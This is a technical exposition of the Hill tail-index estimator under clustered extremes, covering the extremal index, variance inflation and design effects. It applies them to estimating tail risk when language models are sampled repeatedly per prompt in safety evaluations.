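# Estimating the tail index when extreme scores come in clusters, with application to repeated sampling from language models

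## The Hill estimator, clustered extremes and repeated sampling

The Hill estimator is a single number, computed from the largest observations in a sample, that measures how slowly the probability of very large values falls in the upper tail of a distribution. Bruce Hill introduced it in *A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution* (1975), and analysts have since used it to study insurance claims, market losses and network traffic.

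The usual formula for the estimate's error bar holds only if the observations are independent, but large values often come in clusters. One storm raises the waves for many hours, stock market losses bunch together in volatile weeks, and when an evaluator puts the same questions to a language model fifty times each, the worst answers tend to come from a few of the questions. Berghaus and Bücher (2017), in *Weak Convergence of a Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator for the Extremal Index*, describe such clusters as typical of the extremes of a time series. The usual formula counts every value in a cluster as separate evidence, so it gives an error bar that is too narrow.

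### Power-law tails

A distribution has a power-law tail if the probability of exceeding a level $x$ falls, for large $x$, like a negative power of $x$:

$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha} L(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The factor $L$ is "slowly varying", which means that for any fixed $x$, the ratio $L(tx)/L(t)$ tends to 1 as $t$ grows. Constants and logarithms are both slowly varying, and thinking of $L$ as a constant causes few problems. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index. Its reciprocal, $\gamma = 1/\alpha$, is the extreme value index, and a larger $\gamma$ means a heavier tail. If $L$ is constant, doubling the level cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter when $\alpha = 2$, but only to a half when $\alpha = 1$.

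The value of $\gamma$ matters for extrapolating to rare events. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) explains that when the tail is a power law with index $\alpha$, the level that one observation in $t$ exceeds grows like $t^{\gamma}$, again up to a slowly varying factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the level that one observation in a million exceeds is about ten times the level that one in ten thousand exceeds, because the square root of 100 is 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.6, the factor is nearly 16. A small error in $\gamma$ therefore leads to a large error in the estimated level of rare events. This extrapolation assumes a power-law tail. Whether scores of language model output have one is an open question, which Zhou (2026) tested in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*.

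### The estimator and its error

Suppose the tail is an exact power law above some threshold $u$. Among the observations above $u$, the ratio $X/u$ then exceeds a number $y > 1$ with probability $y^{-\alpha}$, so the logarithm of the ratio exceeds $t > 0$ with probability $e^{-\alpha t}$. The log ratio therefore has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha = \gamma$, and the average of the log ratios estimates $\gamma$.

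In practice one of the observations serves as the threshold. Put the $N$ observations in descending order, $X_{(1)} \ge X_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge X_{(N)}$, and choose a number $k$ of them to use. The Hill estimator, in the form that Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) give in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, is

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

Suppose the six largest scores in a sample are 12, 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4, and $k = 5$. The threshold is the smallest of the six, 4. Dividing the other five scores by it gives the ratios 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Their natural logarithms are 1.099, 0.693, 0.405, 0.223 and 0.118, which average 0.51. The estimated tail index is $1/0.51$, or about 2. Because the formula uses only ratios, a change of units does not affect the estimate.

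The error follows from the same exponential distribution. An exponential variable with mean $\gamma$ has variance $\gamma^2$, and the average of $k$ independent ones has variance $\gamma^2/k$. The exact statement, which *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) gives for independent observations, is that

$$\sqrt{k}\,(\hat\gamma - \gamma) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2)$$

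as the sample grows, provided that $k$ grows too, but slowly enough to remain a vanishing fraction of the sample and to keep departures from the exact power law negligible. The conventional 95% interval is then $\hat\gamma \pm 1.96\,\hat\gamma/\sqrt{k}$. For the six scores above it runs from 0.06 to 0.95, which is next to no information. An equally legitimate interval, which comes from solving the same limit for $\gamma$ without first replacing $\gamma$ by its estimate in the variance, runs from 0.27 to 4.1. With five exceedances the normal approximation is not worth much; with several hundred, the two intervals nearly coincide.

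With independent data, the main practical difficulty is choosing $k$. Drees, de Haan and Resnick write the error of the estimate as the sum of a random part, of size about $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, and a bias that arises because the tail is not an exact power law. The estimate is noisy when $k$ is small, but as $k$ grows the bias takes over, because the estimate then includes observations from the body of the distribution, where the power law no longer holds. The usual remedy is to plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a stretch where it is stable, though their paper shows plots in which such a stretch is hard to find. Clustering is a separate problem, which is easier to examine if we assume that $k$ is sensibly chosen and the bias is small.

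### Prompts and completions

In an evaluation by repeated sampling, the evaluator picks $n$ prompts and has the model answer each of them $m$ times. Each answer is called a completion, and the completions of one prompt differ because the model generates text partly at random. Every completion receives a risk score, here a positive number that is higher for worse completions, giving $N = nm$ scores in total. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use this layout to define their rate of unsafe answers, averaging first over independently sampled responses to a prompt and then over prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it with 313 harmful requests and 10,000 completions of each.

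Given the prompt, completions are independent because one draw does not affect the next. In a sample pooled across prompts, however, completions of the same prompt are dependent. Suppose half the prompts in a population never produce a score above $u$, while the other half do so in 20% of completions. A completion of a randomly chosen prompt then scores above $u$ with probability 10%. If it does, the prompt must belong to the second half, so another completion of that prompt will score above $u$ with probability 20%.

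Let $p_i(u)$ be the prompt exceedance probability, the probability that a completion of prompt $i$ scores above $u$. The probability that two completions of a randomly chosen prompt both score above $u$ is the mean of $p_i(u)^2$ over prompts. If the two exceedances were independent, it would be the square of the mean of $p_i(u)$. The difference is the variance of $p_i(u)$ across prompts, so the dependence disappears only if $p_i(u)$ is the same for every prompt.

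The variance of an ordinary average splits in a similar way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into data variance, from differences in expected score between questions, and prediction variance, from sampling the model on a given question. Averaging over more completions per question reduces only the prediction variance.

The analysis so far treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population. Someone who cares only about the $n$ prompts in hand can treat them as fixed, which makes the completions independent, although their distribution still varies from prompt to prompt. However, most conclusions that people want from an evaluation are about untried prompts.

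Angell and colleagues report counts that show how unequal real prompts can be. After 10,000 attempts at each prompt, only 27.1% of the prompts had drawn a harmful completion from Phi-4, and only 17.9% from Olmo-3-7B. All of Olmo-3-7B's harmful outputs, in a pool of more than three million completions, thus came from about 56 prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B, 99.5% of the prompts drew at least one harmful completion, though the rate of harmful output may still differ widely among them. These counts show clustering by prompt, but they are no evidence of a power law, because the judge in that study gives one of only five values and the counts only record whether completions crossed a fixed threshold.

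### The extremal index

Statisticians who work on time series have a standard measure of clustering, the extremal index $\theta$. Take a stationary sequence of $N$ values, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, and set the threshold $u$ so that the expected number of exceedances, $N \cdot P(X > u)$, is some number $\tau$. If the values are independent and $N$ is large, the probability that none of them exceeds $u$ is about $e^{-\tau}$. Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, a paper of 1983, allowed neighbouring values to depend on each other, as long as extremes far apart in the sequence are nearly independent. If the probability converges at all, then

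$$P(\text{maximum} \le u) \to e^{-\theta\tau}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

The number $\theta$ in the exponent is the extremal index. The maximum of $N$ dependent values behaves like the maximum of about $N\theta$ independent values from the same distribution, because both have the same limit. Leadbetter gives the example of a series of independent values in which each value appears twice in a row. A list of $N$ entries then holds only $N/2$ different draws, so its maximum is the maximum of $N/2$ independent values, and $\theta$ is 1/2.

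In that example the exceedances come in pairs, and $\theta = 1/2$ is the reciprocal of the cluster size, which is how $\theta$ is usually interpreted. *Some Variations on the Extremal Index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a series in which each value is the maximum of three consecutive noise terms. One very large noise term appears in three successive values, so exceedances typically come in threes and $\theta$ is 1/3. Leadbetter proved that the number of clusters follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta\tau$ in the limit. With $\tau = 3$ and $\theta = 1/3$, one expects three exceedances but only one cluster. The probability of no exceedances is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, compared with $e^{-3}$, or 5%, for independent data.

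The extremal index $\theta$ measures how much extremes cluster, which is different from correlation. Buriticá and colleagues consider a series in which each value is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus fresh noise. With normally distributed noise, the absolute values of the series have $\theta = 1$ however close $\varphi$ is to 1, so even a strongly correlated series has no clustering in the limit of high thresholds. With noise from a Student distribution, which has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$, the extremal index is $1 - |\varphi|^{\alpha}$. For $\varphi = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 2$, this is 0.19, which gives a mean cluster size of about five. Clusters form because a single huge shock takes several steps to fade below the threshold, and such shocks occur only when the noise has a heavy tail.

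To carry the idea over to prompts, cut the sequence into blocks of $r$ values and let $K$, the cluster size, be the number of exceedances in a block that has at least one. The mean of $K$ is the expected number of exceedances in a block divided by the probability that the block has any:

$$E(K) = \frac{r \, P(X > u)}{P(\text{block maximum} > u)}.$$

Leadbetter showed that this ratio tends to $1/\theta$ as the threshold rises and the blocks lengthen at a suitable rate. In an evaluation the blocks are there from the start, since the $m$ completions of one prompt form a natural block. Call the highest risk score among them the prompt maximum. The corresponding quantity is

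$$\theta = \frac{P(\text{prompt maximum} > u)}{m \, P(\text{score} > u)}.$$

A cluster of completions stays within one block, provided the prompts are not variants of one another, whereas a cluster in a time series may straddle two. But the evaluator chooses the number of completions per prompt, $m$, and it does not grow with the sample as Leadbetter's blocks do. A prompt whose completions score above $u$ 90% of the time yields a cluster of about 9 if $m$ is 10 and about 90 if $m$ is 100. So $\theta$ depends on the model, the set of prompts and the sampling plan, and it cannot fall below $1/m$.

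The statement about $N\theta$ independent values concerns maxima. Drees explains in *Extreme quantile estimation for dependent data, with applications to finance* that dependence shrinks the effective sample size for the maximum by the factor $\theta$, while for other statistics one should expect a larger error but not assume that the same factor applies. Drees also warns that an upper bound on financial risk based on the theory for independent data will often lie far below the true risk.

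### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 200 prompts and draws 50 completions of each, which makes 10,000 risk scores. The evaluator pools them, takes the $k = 500$ highest, and obtains a Hill estimate of $\hat\gamma = 0.5$. The threshold $u$ is the 501st highest score. The 500 exceedances turn out to lie on 20 of the prompts:

| Number of prompts | Exceedances on each | Exceedances in total |
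|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 450 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who ignores the prompts computes a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{500} = 0.022$ and a 95% interval of $0.5 \pm 0.044$, or 0.456 to 0.544. This naive interval looks precise enough to be useful. It implies that the level exceeded by one completion in a million is between about 8 and 12 times the level exceeded by one in ten thousand.

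The table gives reason to doubt it. If we pick one of the 500 exceedances at random, and then another completion of the same prompt at random, the second also exceeds $u$ with probability 40/49, or 82%, compared with 5% for a completion drawn from the whole pool. This is because the first completion has probability 0.9 of coming from one of the ten prompts with 45 exceedances, where 44 of the other 49 completions exceed $u$. Otherwise, 4 of the other 49 do.

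The extremal index at this threshold is just as far from independence. One prompt in ten has a maximum above $u$, and a prompt has 2.5 exceedances on average, so $\theta = 0.1/2.5 = 0.04$. Dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances gives the same value, $20/500$. The mean cluster size is 25, although every prompt has either far fewer or far more than 25 exceedances. The maximum of the 10,000 scores behaves like the maximum of about 400 independent scores.

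This 0.04 should be compared with about 0.37, the ratio we would expect if the 500 exceedances had fallen on the 10,000 completions at random. About 185 of the 200 prompts would then have had at least one exceedance. With 50 completions per prompt and a threshold that 5% of scores exceed, several exceedances will share a prompt by chance, and the ratio for independent data approaches 1 only at much higher thresholds. The observed 0.04 is about a ninth of the value expected by chance and not far above the minimum of $1/50 = 0.02$. The correct width of the interval for $\gamma$ depends on $\theta$ and also on the variation in cluster size, since some clusters have 45 exceedances and others have 5.

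There are four main approaches to clustered scores. Drees (2007) distinguishes the first three in *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence*. The first is to keep all 500 exceedances and the estimate of 0.5, but replace the variance $\gamma^2/k$ with one that allows for the dependence. The second is to keep one score per cluster, usually the highest, and apply methods for independent data. In the example, this leaves 20 prompt maxima. The third is to fit a model of the dependence and estimate the tail from the residuals, which are close to independent if the model is right. The fourth comes from research on language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes each prompt's own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour as the observation and extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities to prompts not yet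 tried.

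## What dependence does to the Hill estimator

Clustering does not change the value that the Hill estimator approaches as the sample grows. With a threshold $u$ fixed in advance, the estimator is the sum of the logarithms of $X/u$ over all scores above $u$, divided by the number of such scores. The expected values of the sum and the count depend only on the distribution of a single score, not on whether the scores above $u$ are scattered or bunched, so the ratio still approaches $\gamma$ in a large enough sample. But when extremes cluster, the sample has to be larger before the sum and the count settle near their expected values.

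### Consistency

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the sample grows. With dependent data, consistency requires some limit on how far the dependence reaches. For example, if a single coin toss at the start determined the tail of every later value, we could not learn about the other possible tail from the series, however long it ran.

The usual limit on dependence is called mixing. A sequence is mixing if its past becomes useless for predicting what happens after a gap, as the gap grows. Of the several versions, Drees uses $\beta$-mixing. Knowing the past can change the probabilities of events after the gap, and $\beta$-mixing requires the largest such change, averaged over possible pasts, to shrink to zero as the gap widens. Under mild conditions, this holds for autoregressions, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus fresh noise, and for the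 ARCH models of finance, in which a large move today raises tomorrow's volatility.

*On tail index estimation using dependent data* (Hsing, 1991) proved that the Hill estimator remains consistent, with an approximately normal error, under many forms of dependence, and treated stationary mixing series in detail. The estimator is consistent if a law of large numbers holds for both the average of the log ratios above the threshold and the average number of exceedances.

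Resnick and Stărică (1995), in *Consistency of Hill's estimator for dependent data*, extended consistency to moving averages of infinite order, where each value is a weighted sum of all past shocks. They worked with the tail empirical process, which records the number of observations above every high level at once. Resnick and Stărică (1998), in *Tail index estimation for dependent data*, then turned to nonlinear series. Their general theorem cuts the series into blocks and asks that the blocks, once trimmed to leave gaps between them, be nearly independent. It also limits clustering within a block. Stated for the threshold $u$ (the theorem asks it of every fixed multiple of $u$ as well), a sufficient condition is

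$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{k-1} P(X_h > u \mid X_0 > u) \to 0.$$

The sum is the expected number of further exceedances among the $k-1$ values after an exceedance. Clusters may therefore be large, and may even grow with the sample size, as long as a typical cluster's share of the $k$ exceedances in use tends to zero. In one simulation of 5,000 values from a series whose true tail index was 0.5, the estimates of $\alpha$ stayed roughly between 0.5 and 0.6.

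The econometrician Jonathan Hill, not to be confused with Bruce Hill, weakened the conditions further. His *On tail index estimation for dependent, heterogeneous data* (Hill, 2005) restricts dependence only among the extremes, because the estimator uses only extreme values. The estimator has a normal limit if the tail is sufficiently regular, recent shocks predict with little error whether a value exceeds a high threshold, and the extremes of those shocks are mixing. These conditions cover many long-memory series, for which ordinary mixing fails or is hard to verify. The published version (Hill, 2010) lists regime-switching autoregressions among the series covered.

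Jonathan Hill's theorems require every observation to have the same distribution but do not require stationarity, which suits repeated sampling. Suppose an evaluator lists completions prompt by prompt, with 50 for each. Completions 49 and 50 share a prompt, but 50 and 51 do not, so the dependence between neighbours changes along the list, which makes it non-stationary. Completions 50 or more places apart always belong to different prompts, so they are independent if the evaluator drew the prompts independently.

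The pooled estimate is therefore consistent for the population's extreme value index as the number of prompts grows. If the prompts stay the same and only the number of completions grows, the estimate converges instead to the index for scores on those particular prompts, which may differ from the population's.

### The variance

Drees derives the size of the error from a tail covariance function. Let $u(x)$ be the level that a fraction $xk/N$ of the observations exceeds on average, so that $u(1)$ is the threshold $u$ and a smaller $x$ means a higher level. For observations $h$ steps apart, let

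$$c_h(x,y) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{N}{k}\, P\big(X_0 > u(x),\ X_h > u(y)\big).$$

The tail covariance function adds these up over all lags:

$$c(x,y) = \min(x,y) + \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \big[c_h(x,y) + c_h(y,x)\big].$$

The quantity $c(x,y)$ describes how the number of values above $u(x)$ in a long stretch of the series varies with the number above $u(y)$. It is the limit of the covariance of the two counts divided by the expected number of values above $u$. For independent data, $c(x,y)$ reduces to $\min(x,y)$.

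Drees assumes that the series mixes fast enough, that the limits $c_h$ exist, that joint exceedances at long lags are rare enough for the sum to converge, and that $k$ is small enough for the bias to vanish. Then $\sqrt{k}(\hat\gamma - \gamma)$ is normal in the limit, with a variance that is a weighted double integral of $c$. With the weights that belong to the Hill estimator, the variance is

$$\gamma^2\left[\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{c(s,t)}{st}\,ds\,dt \;-\; 2\int_0^1 \frac{c(s,1)}{s}\,ds \;+\; c(1,1)\right].$$

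The integrals cancel, so we do not need to know $c$ everywhere. This happens because, under very weak conditions, $c$ is homogeneous, meaning that $c(\lambda x, \lambda y) = \lambda\, c(x,y)$. For example, if we raise both levels until single exceedances are half as frequent, joint exceedances also become half as frequent.

Take the part of the double integral where $s < t$ and substitute $s = wt$. Then $c(s,t) = t\,c(w,1)$ and $ds = t\,dw$, so

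$$\frac{c(s,t)}{st}\,ds = \frac{t\,c(w,1)}{w t^2}\,t\,dw = \frac{c(w,1)}{w}\,dw.$$

The variable $t$ has dropped out, so integrating over it from 0 to 1 changes nothing. This half of the double integral therefore equals $\int_0^1 c(w,1)/w\,dw$, and by symmetry so does the half where $s > t$. Together they cancel the middle term, which leaves $\gamma^2 c(1,1)$.

For independent data $c(1,1) = 1$, which gives back the usual $\gamma^2$. The variance inflation factor $V$, the Hill estimator's variance under dependence divided by its variance for independent data, is therefore

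$$V = c(1,1) = 1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \chi_h, \qquad \chi_h = \lim_{u\to\infty} P(X_h > u \mid X_0 > u).$$

The tail dependence coefficient $\chi_h$ is the limiting probability that an observation is extreme given that the one $h$ steps earlier is. The factor 2 appears because an exceedance has neighbours both before and after it. The standard error becomes $\gamma\sqrt{V/k}$, so $k$ dependent exceedances carry as much information about $\gamma$ as $k/V$ independent ones.

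*Improved estimation of the extreme value index using related variables* (2018) finds the same cancellation in the covariance between the Hill estimates of two related variables. Homogeneity again removes the integrals and leaves only a measure of how often both variables are extreme together. Drees notes that, for a class of series that includes squared ARCH models, the maximum likelihood estimator of $\gamma$ has a similar variance, with $(1+\gamma)^2$ in place of $\gamma^2$, so the factor is not specific to the Hill estimator.

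There is a more direct way to see why only joint exceedances count. To first order, the error of the estimate is the average, over the exceedances, of the log ratio minus $\gamma$. Its variance is a sum over pairs of exceedances, in which each exceedance paired with itself contributes $\gamma^2$. Now take two different observations that both exceed $u$. By homogeneity, the smaller of their log ratios, $M$, is again exponential with mean $\gamma$, and is independent of the distance between the two. Write the log ratios as $M + D_1$ and $M + D_2$, where one of the distances $D_1$ and $D_2$ is zero. The expected product of the two deviations is

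$$E\big[(M + D_1 - \gamma)(M + D_2 - \gamma)\big] = E\big[(M-\gamma)^2\big] = \gamma^2,$$

because $M - \gamma$ has mean zero and $D_1 D_2 = 0$. A dependent pair thus adds $\gamma^2$ whether its two values are nearly identical or far apart.

Leadbetter's series, in which each independent value appears twice in a row, provides a check. An exceedance is followed by its copy with probability 1/2, so $\chi_1 = 1/2$, all other coefficients are zero, and $V = 2$. This is the expected value, since half the observations are copies.

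If all the $\chi_h$ of a series are zero, dependence does not increase the Hill estimator's variance in the limit. *Central limit theory for Peaks-over-Threshold partial sums of long memory linear time* (2025) calls such a series asymptotically independent. *The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010) proves that for certain long-memory series the Hill estimator has variance $\gamma^2/k$, as with independent data, however strong the memory.

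At the other extreme, the sum over lags may diverge. Most theory rules this out with an anticlustering condition. *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series* (Cissokho and Kulik, 2020) states the condition as a requirement that, given an extreme value now, the probability of another one more than $h$ steps away but within the same block goes to zero as $h$ grows. For a moving average whose weights fall like $h^{-b}$, Drees's variance formula for linear series gives a finite value only if $\alpha b > 2$. This problem does not arise for completions of a prompt, because a cluster has at most $m$ members.

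### Cluster sizes

The sum over lags has a simple expression in terms of the cluster size $K$. Take a block of observations that is long compared with a cluster but short enough to contain an exceedance only rarely. If $q$ is the small probability that it contains one, the number of exceedances in the block has mean $q\,E[K]$ and mean square $q\,E[K^2]$. The square of the mean is of order $q^2$ and therefore negligible, so the variance of the number is also close to $q\,E[K^2]$. Since $c(1,1)$ is the limit of this variance divided by the mean,

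$$V = \frac{E[K^2]}{E[K]}.$$

This requires the mean square of the cluster size to converge along with its distribution, which Drees's conditions ensure. The ratio $V$ is the expected size of the cluster that contains a randomly chosen exceedance, since a cluster of 10 is ten times as likely to contain that exceedance as a cluster of 1.

The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so we can also write

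$$V = E[K] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(K)}{E[K]} \;\ge\; E[K] = \frac{1}{\theta}.$$

$V$ equals the mean cluster size only if all clusters have the same size, and is larger otherwise. Dividing $k$ by the mean cluster size, which is the same as multiplying it by the extremal index, therefore corrects too little whenever cluster sizes vary. If half the clusters have one member and half have nine, for example, the mean size is 5 but $V$ is $41/5 = 8.2$.

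The inequality also follows from the limiting variance of a common estimator of $\theta$, the number of blocks that contain an exceedance divided by the number of exceedances. *On the asymptotics of extremal $\ell^p$-blocks cluster inference* (Buriticá and Wintenberger, 2022) gives this variance, which is $\theta^2 V - \theta$ in our notation. A variance cannot be negative, so $V$ is at least $1/\theta$. The variance is zero when all clusters have the same size, because the number of exceedances then determines the number of clusters.

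Drees maintained in 2007 that the extremal index and the cluster size distribution do not determine the Hill estimator's variance. This is wrong, and the formulas in the same paper show why. They concern series of the form $X_t = A_t X_{t-1} + B_t$ with random positive $A_t$ and $B_t$. Let $W_h = (A_1 A_2 \cdots A_h)^{\alpha}$. The paper gives the variance as

$$\gamma^2\left(1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\int_0^1 P(W_h > t)\,dt\right),$$

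so the integral is $\chi_h$. For the clusters it gives

$$\theta_j = \int_0^1 P\big(\text{exactly } j-1 \text{ of } W_1, W_2, \dots \text{ exceed } t\big)\,dt, \qquad P(K = j) = \frac{\theta_j - \theta_{j+1}}{\theta},$$

with $\theta = \theta_1$. Here $\theta_j$ is the probability that an exceedance has exactly $j-1$ later exceedances in its cluster.

The sum of the integrals over all lags is the expected number of later exceedances, which is $\sum_j (j-1)\,\theta_j$. Adding up the formula for $P(K = j)$ from $j$ onwards gives $\theta_j = \theta\,P(K \ge j)$. Therefore

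$$\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \chi_h = \theta \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (j-1)\,P(K \ge j) = \frac{\theta}{2}\,E[K(K-1)].$$

Doubling this and adding 1 gives $V = 1 + \theta E[K^2] - \theta E[K]$. Every exceedance has some number of successors, so the $\theta_j$ sum to 1, which gives $\theta E[K] = 1$. Hence $V = \theta E[K^2] = E[K^2]/E[K]$.

The variance depends on the $\chi_h$ only through their sum, which counts pairs of exceedances regardless of the distance between them, so the cluster sizes determine it. Drees argues that they do not, because the variance involves the distribution of every $W_h$. The cluster sizes do leave each separate $\chi_h$ undetermined, but the variance requires only the sum. Drees is right that $\theta$ alone is not enough. The paper's other examples are also correct, such as the probability that several consecutive values all exceed a threshold, which depends on the order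 of events within a cluster.

### An autoregressive series

In the first-order autoregression $X_t = \varphi X_{t-1} + Z_t$, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 and heavy-tailed noise $Z_t$, everything has a closed form. After a huge shock the series shrinks by about the factor $\varphi$ at each step, so if $X_0$ exceeds $u$, then $X_h$ does so too when $X_0/u$ is larger than $\varphi^{-h}$, which has probability $\varphi^{\alpha h}$. So $\chi_h = \varphi^{\alpha h}$, and summing the geometric series gives the factor that Drees reports:

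$$V = \frac{1 + \varphi^{1/\gamma}}{1 - \varphi^{1/\gamma}}.$$

For $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, $\varphi^{1/\gamma} = 0.64$ and $V = 1.64/0.36 = 4.56$. The extremal index is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$, so the mean cluster size is $1/0.36 = 2.78$. The value of $V$ is larger than this mean because cluster sizes vary. The probability that a cluster has at least $j$ members is $0.64^{\,j-1}$, so many clusters have a single member and a few are long.

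The same coefficient degrades the Hill estimator more when the tail is heavier, because larger shocks take longer to decay below the threshold. The table shows this for $\varphi = 0.8$. Its last column gives the probability, under the normal approximation, that the conventional 95% interval contains the true $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Mean cluster size $1/\theta$ | $V$ | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
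|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.69 | 2.39 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 4.56 | 64% |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 49% |

Correcting the middle case with $1/\theta$ instead of $V$ would raise coverage from 64% to 87%. In this model $V = 2/\theta - 1$, so when clustering is strong, the mean cluster size $1/\theta$ accounts for only about half of the inflation.

### Completions of one prompt

The $m$ completions of a prompt have no natural order. They are exchangeable, meaning that any two of them are related in the same way, so a single coefficient $\chi$ replaces the sequence $\chi_1, \chi_2, \dots$. An exceedance has $m - 1$ fellow completions, and each exceeds the threshold with probability $\chi$. The expected size of its cluster, counting itself, is

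$$V = 1 + (m-1)\,\chi.$$

We can reach the same formula by combining several Hill estimates, a problem that *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) treats for samples with dependent tails. Put the first completion of every prompt into one sample, the second completion of every prompt into another, and so on. Each of the $m$ samples consists of independent scores and has about $k/m$ exceedances, so its Hill estimate has variance $\gamma^2 m/k$. By the covariance result in *Improved estimation of the extreme value index using related variables*, any two of these estimates have correlation $\chi$. The average of $m$ estimates with equal variances and common correlation $\chi$ has variance

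$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\gamma^2 m}{k}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\chi\big] = \frac{\gamma^2}{k}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\chi\big].$$

Survey statisticians call this expression the design effect, a term Leslie Kish made standard. If a survey interviews $m$ people in each of several villages, the variance of its estimated average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the same total number of people were chosen at random from the whole country. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two people from the same village. For the Hill estimator, $\rho$ is replaced by $\chi$, the limit at high thresholds $u$ of the correlation between the events that one completion of a prompt exceeds $u$ and that another does. The correlation between the scores themselves cannot be used in place of $\chi$, just as it cannot be used in place of the extremal index.

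### The running example, corrected

In the running example, 500 exceedances fall on 20 of 200 prompts, with 45 on each of ten prompts and 5 on each of another ten. From the cluster sizes,

$$V = \frac{10 \cdot 45^2 + 10 \cdot 5^2}{500} = \frac{20{,}500}{500} = 41.$$

If $\chi$ is the probability of 40/49 found earlier, the design-effect form gives the same number, $1 + 49 \cdot 40/49 = 41$.

The standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{41}$, from 0.022 to 0.143, and the 95% interval widens from 0.456–0.544 to 0.22–0.78. With the wider interval, the level that one completion in a million exceeds is between about 3 and 36 times the level that one in ten thousand exceeds, compared with 8 to 12 times under the naive interval. If 41 is the correct factor for the variance, the naive interval contains the true $\gamma$ only about 24% of the time.

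The 500 exceedances carry about as much information as $500/41$, or about 12, independent ones. Multiplying $k$ by the extremal index gives 20, the number of prompts with any exceedance. That would be the correct effective number if each of those prompts had 25 exceedances, but ten of them supply 90% of the total, so the effective number is close to ten.

With so little information, the normal approximation is doubtful, and solving the limit for $\gamma$ gives a quite different interval, from 0.32 to 1.14. Pairs that occur by chance have a smaller effect. At a threshold that 5% of scores exceed, the same calculation would give $V = 3.45$ for independent completions, when the correct value is 1. Removing the pairs expected by chance lowers $V$ from 41 to about 38.5 and the standard error to 0.139.

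The formula also shows what further sampling would achieve. Keep the threshold and $\chi$ as they are, and vary the size of the evaluation:

| Prompts | Completions of each | Expected exceedances | $V$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.158 |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.144 |
| 200 | 50 | 500 | 41 | 0.143 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 82 | 0.143 |
| 400 | 50 | 1,000 | 41 | 0.101 |

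Going from 10 completions per prompt to 100 barely changes the standard error, because $V$ grows almost as fast as the number of exceedances. Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error by the usual factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Extra completions can still reduce bias by allowing a higher threshold.

All these figures use the 82% observed at $u$ as the value of $\chi$, which is a limit at ever higher thresholds. This assumes that completions of a prompt which exceed $u$ together also tend to exceed much higher levels together. But a prompt might affect only how often its completions cross $u$, with the height of each one above $u$ drawn independently from the same distribution for all prompts. In that case, the log ratios would be independent despite the clustering, $\chi$ would be zero, and the naive standard error of 0.022 would be correct.

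## First view: use every extreme score and correct the error

Clustering does not change the quantity the Hill estimator estimates. It only makes the error bar wrong, so the most direct response is to keep the pooled estimate and correct the error bar.

### The case for the direct approach

The theory goes back to an unpublished manuscript of 1990, part of which appeared as *On the distribution of tail array sums for strongly mixing stationary sequences* (Leadbetter, Rootzén and de Haan, 1998). A tail array sum is the sum of a function's values over all observations above a high threshold. The number of exceedances and the total of their log ratios are both tail array sums. The Hill estimator is the total divided by the number, so if the two sums are jointly close to normal, the estimator is also close to normal.

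This approach needs only mild conditions. Rootzen, in *Weak convergence of the tail empirical function for dependent sequences*, gives three: the moments of the cluster sizes must stay bounded, dependence must fade between observations that are far apart in the sequence, and the covariance between the numbers of exceedances at different levels must converge. An evaluation by repeated sampling meets the first condition because a prompt cannot have more than $m$ exceedances. It meets the second if the evaluator draws the prompts independently. It meets the third if the tendency of completions to exceed a threshold together stabilizes as the threshold rises, which can be checked only with data.

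This approach does not require deciding where one cluster ends and the next begins. Drees grants that keeping one value per cluster works well for short, clearly separate events such as storms at sea. Financial returns, however, go through long volatile periods, and keeping one value from each would discard most of the exceedances. The rules for separating clusters also involve subjective choices whose effect on accuracy is hard to assess.

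The other alternative is to model the dependence. Drees concedes that the right model often gives a more precise estimate, but warns that such estimates are very sensitive to departures from the model. Drees (2018), in *Bootstrapping Empirical Processes of Cluster Functionals with Application to Extremograms*, adds that in most applications no particular model of the extremes is an obvious choice, so an analyst who picks one risks a possibly large error that nobody can quantify. The best argument for the direct approach is that if the analyst misjudges the dependence, the interval has the wrong width but the estimate still converges to $\gamma$, whereas a wrong model can shift the estimate itself.

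This approach needs a good estimate of the variance $\sigma^2 = \gamma^2 V$. As we saw, a value of $V$ computed from the cluster sizes alone can be far off at the threshold in use, so the methods below estimate the variance from the log ratios.

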